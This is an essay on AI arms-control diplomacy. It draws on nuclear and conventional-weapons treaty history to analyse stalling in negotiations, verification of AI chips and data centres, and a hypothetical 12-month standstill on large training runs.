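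Deadlines worked better at first in UN climate talks. According to SPERI's *Beyond ‘Deadline Multilateralism’*, they worked at Rio and partly worked at Kyoto, where negotiators left so many details open that they needed four more years to settle them. The deadline then failed at The Hague, and governments had to repair the deal over the following months.

A deadline puts more pressure on states when something happens automatically on that date. The Chemical Weapons Convention closed for signature on the day it entered into force, and several states signed at the last minute, according to Opinio Juris' *International Law as Behavior Symposium* (2015). The date also spurred the US Senate, which approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The United States could have joined later, but the other members would then have set up the inspection body without it.

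### NATO's dual-track decision

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no land-based missile of similar range there. On 12 December 1979 its foreign and defence ministers, without France, decided that the United States would station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, and would also offer Moscow talks on limiting both sides' missiles of this kind. The American deployment would begin in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then, according to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO’s Dual-Track Decision* (1979).

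NATO's ministers said in their communiqué that a commitment to deploy would "provide the foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations" (NATO, 1979). They required any limits to be equal for both sides and verifiable. They also promised to reconsider how many missiles NATO needed in light of concrete results from the talks, so Moscow could expect to gain something from a partial concession.

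Unlike with an ordinary negotiating deadline, NATO could carry out its threat without Soviet consent and kept preparing to do so during the talks, so it did not need a new decision to punish Moscow when the date came. But the Americans needed the time to finish the missiles anyway, so they gave up nothing by talking, and Soviet leaders could reasonably suspect that the talks were meant to make the missiles acceptable to European voters.

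The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan had just proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds in place and the United States had none, so many observers suspected that Washington had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe, and NATO would have given up the Pershing II. Neither government accepted it.

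Soviet leaders also had a reason to wait, because hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating against the missiles and a NATO government might have backed out. None of the first host countries did. In November 1983 the West German parliament approved deployment, and the Soviet Union broke off the negotiations, according to the encyclopedia entry *NATO Double-Track Decision*. The deadline therefore led to deployment without a treaty.

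Negotiations resumed in March 1985, now combined with talks on long-range weapons and missile defence. According to the State Department history *Milestones*, Moscow refused for more than a year to settle the medium-range missiles separately unless Washington gave up its missile defence research. Mikhail Gorbachev first offered to reconsider this position at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

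The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records a meeting of the Soviet leadership on 26 February 1987, at which Gorbachev said the Geneva talks were coming to a dead end and spoke of shutting down the current rounds if the Americans kept "dragging it out". By then, each side had suspected the other of stalling. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, although he called this a step backwards. Gorbachev announced the change within days. Moscow later agreed to give up its newly deployed SS-23 missiles too, according to History News Network.

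The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years of its entry into force, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016). The treaty also introduced new verification measures, and most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side, according to documents from the National Security Archive. It lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

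### Why the treaty came four years late

Some historians and politicians give NATO's firmness most of the credit. ENRS, a European network that studies twentieth-century history, argues that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology, so the decision began the end of Soviet superpower status. The New Republic treats the wider claim, that Reagan's tough defence policies won the Cold War, as a myth. Others credit Gorbachev's wish for disarmament and his need to spend less on weapons.

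| Period | NATO's new missiles | Soviet leader | Soviet position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | About to arrive | Yuri Andropov | No deal that allows any of them | Walkout |
| 1985–86 | Arriving | Mikhail Gorbachev | A deal only with limits on missile defence | No treaty |
| 1987 | Largely in place | Mikhail Gorbachev | A separate deal | Treaty in ten months |

Neither the missiles nor a new leader alone explains the timing. Andropov faced the same threat and walked out, and Gorbachev insisted on the package for almost two years. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton place the treaty in the context of Gorbachev's much larger 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons. On that view, he wanted cuts for his own reasons and accepted the ones he could get.

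I think the deployment mainly shaped the treaty's terms, and Gorbachev's decisions determined its timing. Without the new missiles, the United States would have had little to offer in return for the SS-20s. But we can't know what Gorbachev would have done without the Pershings, and Soviet economic problems might have led him to cut the SS-20s anyway.

A government could copy the dual-track decision in AI talks by announcing that it will start a much larger training run on a fixed date unless the other side signs. This would be riskier than NATO's threat. Inspectors could watch soldiers crush a Pershing missile, but nobody could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy of a trained model. The run might also create the system that the treaty was meant to prevent. Tighter export controls on chips, or a smaller treaty among allies that opens for signature on the deadline, would penalize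 a stalling government without that danger. Both need advance preparation, as the missiles did.

### Fissile material and the single veto

The longest-running deadlock under a consensus rule concerns fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear bombs need. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban making it for weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks.

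The conference has never got past the early stages of negotiating the treaty. A committee on the treaty met for a few weeks in 1998. China then wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, but the United States opposed holding them. In 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan prevented them from carrying it out and has blocked negotiations since. It argues that a ban covering only new production would lock in India's advantage. It also objects that, since 2008, India has been allowed to import uranium for civilian reactors, which leaves more of its own uranium for bombs.

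Between about 2010 and 2015, Pakistan brought three more plutonium-producing reactors into operation at Khushab. It gained time to build, but I would not call it a false negotiator, because it openly states its objection, which is about the substance.

Governments can take a blocked text to a body that votes. In August 1996 India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the nuclear test ban. Australia brought the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3, though the vote could not make India sign. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries, and the General Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

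### The Oslo Process on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, could not agree to negotiate a ban. About 30 of them had asked for a stronger mandate, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. On the last day of the meeting, Norway announced that it would start separate talks.

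The timetable below comes from the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012).

| Meeting | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, February 2007 | 46 | Commit to a binding treaty by the end of 2008 |
| Lima, May 2007 | 67 | Discuss a first draft |
| Vienna, December 2007 | 138 | Discuss a revised draft |
| Wellington, February 2008 | 82 | Commit to finish the treaty in Dublin |
| Dublin, May 2008 | 107 | Adopt the treaty |
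| Oslo, December 2008 | 94 | Sign it |

Wan and colleagues name four differences from the parent convention: a shared goal before the talks began, a two-year deadline, voting, and a place for civil society groups. The participants adopted the final text by acclamation, without needing a vote. The possibility of a vote probably still mattered, since a state that expects to lose one has a reason to settle for a change of wording.

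Two other rules made stalling difficult. Only states that had accepted the Wellington commitment could take part in Dublin, so a government that wanted to delay a ban would first have had to promise to conclude one. Other states could only observe. The organisers in Wellington left the draft unchanged and put proposed amendments in a separate document, so objections did not add brackets to the draft, as they do in a rolling text.

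The old forum reacted to the competition in November 2007, when its members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions the following year. openDemocracy called this agreement weak and typical of talks under a consensus rule. The members never adopted a protocol on cluster munitions.

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Oslo treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories and think that, because of the treaty, using these weapons does more damage to a country's reputation. The coalition also included users and producers such as Britain, France and Germany, which had stocks to destroy. They had no veto but still won concessions. For example, the treaty lets members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapons, which mattered to allies of the United States.

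### An AI treaty without the leading developers

An Oslo-style treaty on fissile material would mostly bind countries that do not make any for weapons. A treaty capping AI training would have the same weakness if the United States and China stayed out, since their companies train the most capable systems. Finke's design for such a cap is based on the assumption that the NATO states and China have signed and that outsiders are much less capable. He suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can be legal grounds for leaving a treaty. A treaty without the leading developers would face such outsiders from the start.

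Companies might also move their work outside the member countries. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, observe that companies, unlike armies, can relocate to countries with laxer rules. They cite Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union, although withholding a product is not the same as moving. If development shifted to countries with fewer safeguards, the treaty could do harm.

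The case for a smaller treaty is stronger if its members control something the leading developers need. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make much of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, memory and processors. Their governments could let them sell only to data centres that accept inspection. The United States and China would both press these governments not to, and China would try harder to make its own chips.

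The Oslo model suits limits on use better than limits on training. Many countries will buy autonomous weapons and AI services, so a coalition of buyers could restrict its members' own use and refuse to buy from suppliers. A finished treaty would also give willing governments an alternative to negotiating a rolling text indefinitely. I think such a treaty is worth having for particular uses of AI. For a training cap, it makes sense mainly as preparation, so that members can test inspections on their own data centres and have a text ready if the two leading countries change their minds.

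### Signing and ratifying

Even governments that vote for a treaty may never ratify it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements to see whether design features predict the share of signatories that fail to ratify. They tested the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether a treaty had two parties or many. None had a statistically significant relationship with that share. If anything, signatories were slightly more likely to ratify treaties with more verification.

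If the result holds for AI, a government has less reason to give up inspections in the hope that other countries will ratify. The evidence is limited because the gaps come mostly from a handful of treaties, and the number of verification mechanisms is a crude measure of how intrusive they are. Governments that feared inspections may also have refused to sign at all, and the gap would not include them.

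A treaty's design can still determine how much damage each missing ratification does. The cluster munitions treaty needed ratification by any 30 states and entered into force in August 2010, 20 months after it opened for signature. The nuclear test ban treaty, which names the states that must ratify, has still not entered into force after 30 years.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The longer a treaty waits, the more likely it is that a new government will take over and abandon it, as President Trump did when he "unsigned" the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. A government that wants to stall can therefore sign to relieve the pressure and let its parliament delay ratification. An incentive to ratify early, such as a seat on the body that writes the inspection rules, would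 counter this, as the chemical treaty's start date did.

### A rule for leaving

A government facing a suspected staller has to decide when to stop talking. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. The government stays another month if

s × h × V > c

Here s is the chance that the rival is sincere, h is the chance of reaching a deal in a given month if it is, and V is the value of that deal compared with leaving. The variable c is how much worse one more month without limits is than acting outside the talks.

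If V is 100, h is 5% and c is 2, the government should stay while s is above 40%. In the earlier example of repeated delays, the chance that the rival is sincere falls to 55% after one delay, 26% after two and just under 10% after three. If each month brings another delay, the government should leave after the second delay. A standstill that cuts c to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 10%, so the government would leave only after the third delay.

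| Cost of another month (c) | Stay while the chance of sincerity is above | Leave after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | Third delay |
| 1 | 20% | Third delay |
| 2 | 40% | Second delay |
| 3 | 60% | First delay |
| 5 | 100% | Leave at once |

At a cost of 5, the government should quit even if it knows its rival is sincere, because the talks are too slow to be worth the wait. This could happen late in a race, when a month's delay matters most.

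When to leave also depends on how often sincere parties run late. If accidents delay 60% of rounds instead of 30%, the chance that the other party is sincere is still 46% after three delays and falls to 34% only after the fourth. With a cost of 2, the government should then wait two delays longer than it would at 30%.

The cost, c, is the easiest part to get wrong. It includes only the part of what the rival builds in a month that the government could have prevented by leaving. If leaving would let the government tighten export controls with its allies, c may be large. If the rival would build just as fast either way, c is close to zero and there is little reason to leave. A government that can tighten controls while it keeps talking doesn't need to choose between the two.

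A staller that knows the rule can also exploit it. If it expects its rival to leave after the second delay, it can make a minor concession after the first. To prevent this, the government could count only movement on the most important clauses, such as inspections or the level of the cap, as progress. It should also judge the other side shortly after a deadline rather than shortly before it, since sincere parties also hold back concessions until the deadline.

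### Leaving by mistake

In the first example, a government that leaves after the second delay abandons 20 stallers and about seven sincere parties out of 100 rivals. If it left after the first delay, it would abandon 24 sincere parties.

Such a mistake could start a race that both sides wanted to avoid. The race may be hard to stop, because each government will take the other's new data centres as proof that the other was stalling all along.

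A government that walks away from a treaty may get a worse one later. The Europeans refused Iran's offer of limited enrichment in 2005, when Iran had no large enrichment plant running, and they never got a better offer. Iran might have broken that deal, though.

Leaving the talks can also lead to war, even when the delay was purely accidental, as in Dong's model. After an attack on data centres, the attacker might not know where the other side's models had gone, just as inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing.

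If walking out would have consequences like these, the deal is worth more compared with leaving, so V should be higher. In the example, raising V to 200 lowers the threshold to 20%, so the government would stay until the third delay.

Governments can also make it easier to resume talks after a walkout. The Soviet walkout of 1983 lasted about 15 months, and the two sides signed a treaty less than three years after they resumed. A government that suspends talks on AI could announce what would bring it back, such as written agreement on inspections, and keep any channel for reporting AI accidents open in the meantime. A sincere rival wrongly suspected of stalling would then know how to restart the talks.

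## Can limits and inspections begin before the treaty is finished?

Governments can start limits and inspections before finishing a treaty, and have done so several times. The 2013 freeze on Iran's nuclear programme, for example, meant that missing three deadlines did the six powers little harm. For advanced AI, governments could begin within months with declarations, chip counts and visits to large data centres. Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder, and a standstill that relied on chip counts alone would slow AI development without stopping it.

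### What the law of treaties allows

Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. They can write this into the treaty or agree on it separately. The obligations are binding while they last, but a state can end them by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

The members of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe applied all of it provisionally from July 1992, almost four months before it entered into force. In September 2013 Syria promised to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at once, although the convention normally takes effect for new members after 30 days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before Syria's membership took effect.

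Provisional arrangements can also last much longer than planned. In 1947, 23 countries negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They began applying it provisionally in 1948 while they waited for the charter of a world trade organisation, which the US Congress never approved. GATT remained provisional for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

Some governments will be wary because provisional obligations can be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators held that the treaty had bound Russia anyway, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. National law can also be an obstacle. An American president who agreed to apply a training cap provisionally might still need Congress to impose it on private companies.

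Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force. This duty starts only at signature, so it does not restrain a government that is stalling over a draft. A signatory can also end the duty by declaring that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Building more data centres would probably not defeat the purpose of a training cap, but training a model far above the cap in the last week before entry into force might. Negotiators could settle such questions by listing the forbidden acts in the treaty.

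Neither article helps much while the main terms are still in dispute, so governments have to write a separate interim agreement, as Iran and the six powers did, or make parallel promises.

### The test-ban monitoring network

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires its verification system to be ready when it enters into force. The signatories therefore set up a commission in Vienna that November to build the system, and they have funded the work ever since. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities, which comprise 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, are now operating.

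| Type of station | Planned number | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sounds in the oceans |

The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. About 20 seismic stations recorded the first, in October 2006, which had a force of less than one kiloton. More than 100 stations recorded the sixth, in September 2017, which by most estimates exceeded 100 kilotons. Shock waves show that something exploded but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, and a station in northern Canada picked some up about two weeks after the 2006 test. The stations found no such gas after the 2009 test.

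In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear tests, which Russia denied. An on-site inspection could have settled the question, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which it has not yet done.

Governments found the network easy to accept because a seismometer works from thousands of kilometres away and reveals little except explosions. A training run gives off no comparable signal, so AI inspectors would need access that the test-ban signatories have never had to grant. Still, governments that could not agree to be bound by the test ban did agree to build and pay for an inspection system. They could do the same for AI by training inspectors and testing equipment at data centres whose owners volunteer.

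### Cuts without a treaty in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons (about 2,100 artillery shells and missile warheads) and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for its agreement. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two men had signed that July, had taken nine years of intermittent negotiation.

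To move quickly, the two governments did without inspections or an exchange of figures. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises, and outsiders can't check whether it did. The circumstances were also unusual. After the attempted coup in Moscow that August, Bush feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons, and his own commanders had little use for nuclear artillery in a reunited Germany. Both governments were giving up weapons they wanted to be rid of, and neither Washington nor Beijing sees advanced AI that way.

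A moratorium, in which a state voluntarily suspends a military activity, is the more common form of unilateral restraint. Simon Cleobury describes moratoria as politically but not legally binding in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A state can revoke one at any time, and usually nobody verifies compliance. Their record is mixed. Four nuclear powers have stopped making fissile material for weapons without persuading China or Pakistan to negotiate a ban.

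Cleobury also credits the five main nuclear powers' moratorium on testing with preparing the way for the test ban. That is only partly right, because France and China both tested while negotiators were drafting the treaty. China's last test came in July 1996, weeks before the text was ready. A moratorium that only some participants observe gives the others time to finish their programmes.

Cleobury sees an advantage in letting each state word its own AI moratorium, because this avoids years of argument over definitions. He acknowledges that differently worded promises invite disputes about what each state has promised.

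### What inspectors could check, and how soon

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways one government could check another's AI programme, assuming the other would spend billions of dollars on cheating. The table gives their estimates of how long each method would take to prepare, counting from November 2024.

| Method | What it detects | Preparation time | What a rival learns |
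|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Nothing alone, but gives inspectors figures to check | Under 1 year | Total computing power and its location |
| Physical chip counts | Missing or swapped chips | Under 1 year | Layout and security of the site |
| Monitored gates and fences | Chips entering or leaving | Under 2 years | Deliveries and daily routine |
| Satellites | New data centres and power plants | Under 1 year | Little |
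| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and broken promises | Under 1 year | Whatever the staff reveal |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Prevents most large training runs | Under 1 year | Hardware layout, but no code |
| Repeating samples of past work | False records of what chips did | 1–5 years | Code and models, unless the checking site is secure |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved | 2–4 years | Approximate locations |
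| Tamper-proof devices on or beside chips | Forbidden computing | 2–5 years | Very little, if the device is secure |

Inspectors can check a government's chip declaration by asking to see a random sample of the chips. Suppose a government declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would learn almost nothing about the models run at the site. But checking chips at declared sites can't reveal a data centre that the government never declared.

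Intelligence agencies have to look for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and can probably find those with 10,000. They think it is unclear whether agencies can find sites with 1,000 chips, and that sites with fewer than 100 are very difficult to find. An AI data centre is hard to tell from other large buildings in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

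Finding out what a declared chip is doing is harder. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, whereas answering users' questions needs heavy traffic only within a small group. Inspectors could therefore have the operator connect groups of, say, 128 chips only by slow links, and use cameras to check that nobody changes the cables, without reading any code. This could hamper services that handle video, and it will stop working if engineers learn to train large models over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart still consider it one of the best options for a treaty that governments need soon.

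Another option is to give inspectors brief access to the code. They would record the chips' power use while the operator ran an approved model. After that, they would monitor only the power readings and return if the readings changed. Without that first visit, an operator could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower.

The on-chip devices would intrude least, but they are not ready. A year after Scher and Thiergart's review, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take two to five more years. Governments could then fit the devices to existing chips in one or two years if they already knew where the chips were. In 2026, Finke still planned for a treaty whose members could not switch off each other's chips.

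Governments can start before the verification devices are ready only if they give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a tradeoff between access and technology. A government that wants to stall can insist on waiting for the devices, whereas a sincere one should accept chip counts in the meantime.

Governments can do much of the preparation on their own. Scher and colleagues list steps that Washington could take now, including tracking chips and funding trial inspections. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 would also force AI companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A government that has already registered its own companies' chips can't later claim that it needs another year to find them.

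### Staged treaties and where the limits come

Scher and colleagues sketch a route to their treaty in six stages, which they describe as one possible path and not a recommendation.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
2. They exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs.
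3. They negotiate limits and test inspection methods.
4. The limits take effect.
5. Governments direct resources to the problems they must solve before anyone can build superintelligence safely.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

This staged approach resembles how arms control has often developed, and the first two stages would make the later ones easier to verify. But both countries could spend years in the first three stages, meet every requirement, and still train ever larger models.

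Under the draft, each government would have 120 days after the limits take effect to gather its AI chips into declared sites and submit a register, which it would then update every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also suggest a quicker start, with ten days to declare sites holding more than 100,000 H100s and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that starting with the largest sites could give a state more opportunities to hide chips.

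The draft treaty would also let either side stall inspections. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

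Finke's two-stage agreement would cap compute first and give an organisation up to five years to write the conditions for raising the cap. It is modelled on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, although the members of that convention committed themselves to research and left binding cuts for later. If the members of Finke's agreement could not settle the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

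For the first five years, delay would not give anyone more freedom to build. Near the end, a government that wanted to build could reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. Finke recognises that developers who expect an agreement to lapse may prepare for the lapse. If the cap continued by default, a government content with the freeze could block any relaxation. As a variation, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions. This would weaken both vetoes if no single country in that group could block a decision.

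### A 12-month standstill, worked through

Governments could use the same principle on a smaller scale while they negotiate. In the hypothetical design below, the United States and China agree on 1 March 2027 to a 12-month halt on all training runs above 10^26 FLOP. They count initial training and later reinforcement learning together, so that nobody can split a run in two to avoid the limit.

The cap determines which data centres matter. Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates that an H100 runs at half its top speed, or about 10^15 operations a second.

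| H100s working together | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | About 4 months |
| 3,200 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | About 3 years |

A hidden site with fewer than 3,200 chips could not break the cap during the standstill, so each government declares every site with more than 3,000. Intelligence agencies would probably find an undeclared site with 10,000 chips. Sites with between about 3,200 and 10,000 chips could break the cap and would be harder to find, so inspectors would depend on factory records and whistleblowers to detect them.

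The standstill counts from a baseline date that has already passed, 1 December 2026. A model that crossed the cap after that date goes into sealed storage, even if its developer finished it before the agreement. Otherwise companies would rush to complete large runs during the talks, as the nuclear powers rushed to test in the weeks before their 1958 moratorium. Chips installed after the baseline may run finished models but may not train new ones, so the response window shrinks more slowly. Governments would get the full benefit only if they announced the baseline when the talks opened, because developers would have no reason to hold back until they heard about it.

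| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Both governments halt training runs above the cap |
| Day 10 | Each declares its sites with more than 100,000 H100s |
| Day 30 | Each declares all sites above 3,000 and every training run above 10^25 FLOP since the baseline |
| Day 90 | Inspectors have visited all the largest sites and a random fifth of the others |
| Month 6 | Slow links are working at sites above 10,000, and negotiators have settled the inspection clauses |
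| Month 12 | The governments sign a treaty and apply its limits provisionally, or the standstill ends |

If a country declares 100 smaller sites and five of the declarations are false, inspectors who visit 20 sites chosen at random have a 68% chance of catching at least one false declaration, provided they can recognise it on site. That is about twice the detection rate that deters cheating in Gan's model.

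The early deadlines also give evidence about whether a government is stalling. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance its rival is stalling, and that 60% of stallers would miss the deadline for the 30-day declaration but only 10% of sincere governments would. The chance that the rival is stalling rises to 60% if it misses the deadline and falls to 10% if it meets it. These figures are invented. An ordinary round of talks gives much weaker evidence, because sincere governments are often late too.

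If the standstill lapsed after a missed deadline, a government that wanted to stall could miss one on purpose and resume the work it had paused. Only a government that has kept to the timetable should therefore be able to end the standstill early, and it should have countermeasures ready, such as tighter export controls on chips. Its rival could still walk out, but it would be openly breaking the agreement and would face those countermeasures. If both sides meet the early deadlines but don't finish the treaty, they could renew the standstill for three months at a time, with a new task to complete each time.

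### How the standstill could fail

The first 90 days are the riskiest. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could break the cap in 12 days while its owner claimed to be serving customers. The 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium had a similar weakness, since nobody built the monitoring posts. Both governments could reduce the risk by admitting resident observers to their few largest sites in the first week, before anyone has worked out how to inspect the rest.

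A standstill also tends to preserve whatever lead exists when it starts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are generally at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Under the cap, a follower could close part of the gap by training models with up to 10^26 FLOP, but the leader would still have its larger finished models. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, perhaps the right to buy more American chips for data centres that accept inspection. Washington could object that Chinese chipmakers would keep improving during the standstill. Limiting it to 12 months makes both sides' objections easier to accept.

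The standstill could also end up replacing the treaty, as GATT replaced the trade organisation its members had planned. That might be tolerable if the limits stayed effective, but a fixed compute cap weakens each year as algorithms improve.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. Suppose that without the standstill developers would also use four times as much computing power in their largest runs each year. The effective size of those runs would then grow 12-fold a year. With computing power frozen, it would still triple. On a logarithmic scale, that is 44% of normal progress, so a 12-month standstill would delay later systems by a little under seven months.

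Even that may be too generous, because the standstill leaves many chips free for research. In a year, one data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete about 31 training runs just below the cap, each testing a different method. Capping a site's total training, or using slow links to restrict most chips to running finished models, would close much of this gap. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, but that seems too contentious for an interim agreement, and inspectors could not enforce it by counting chips.

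A simpler remedy is to lower the cap by about 9% a month, which cancels a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. After 12 months the cap would be about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A government that dragged out the talks to keep building would face a tighter limit each month. The schedule should follow measured progress, because a cap that fell faster than algorithms improved would block work the governments had meant to allow.

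### When one company slows down

Companies can also limit themselves voluntarily. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the company's models to safety-related projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

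Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It matters less for the world as a whole, because other developers continue their work and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. The delay would achieve more if other companies followed.

Anthropic wants other AI companies to follow its example, but they have less reason to do so than Gorbachev had to match American nuclear cuts in 1991. A company that keeps training while a competitor waits can win the competitor's customers. According to a summary published by Fudan University in Shanghai, one report proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

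Anthropic's delay could still be used to test inspection methods. The company could let outside inspectors examine its chip records and power readings from those six weeks and try to confirm that no large training run took place. The inspectors could then publish how long the check took, how confident they were, and what they needed to see. If a willing company's records proved too sensitive to share or too ambiguous to interpret, governments would learn this before relying on the same methods in a standstill.
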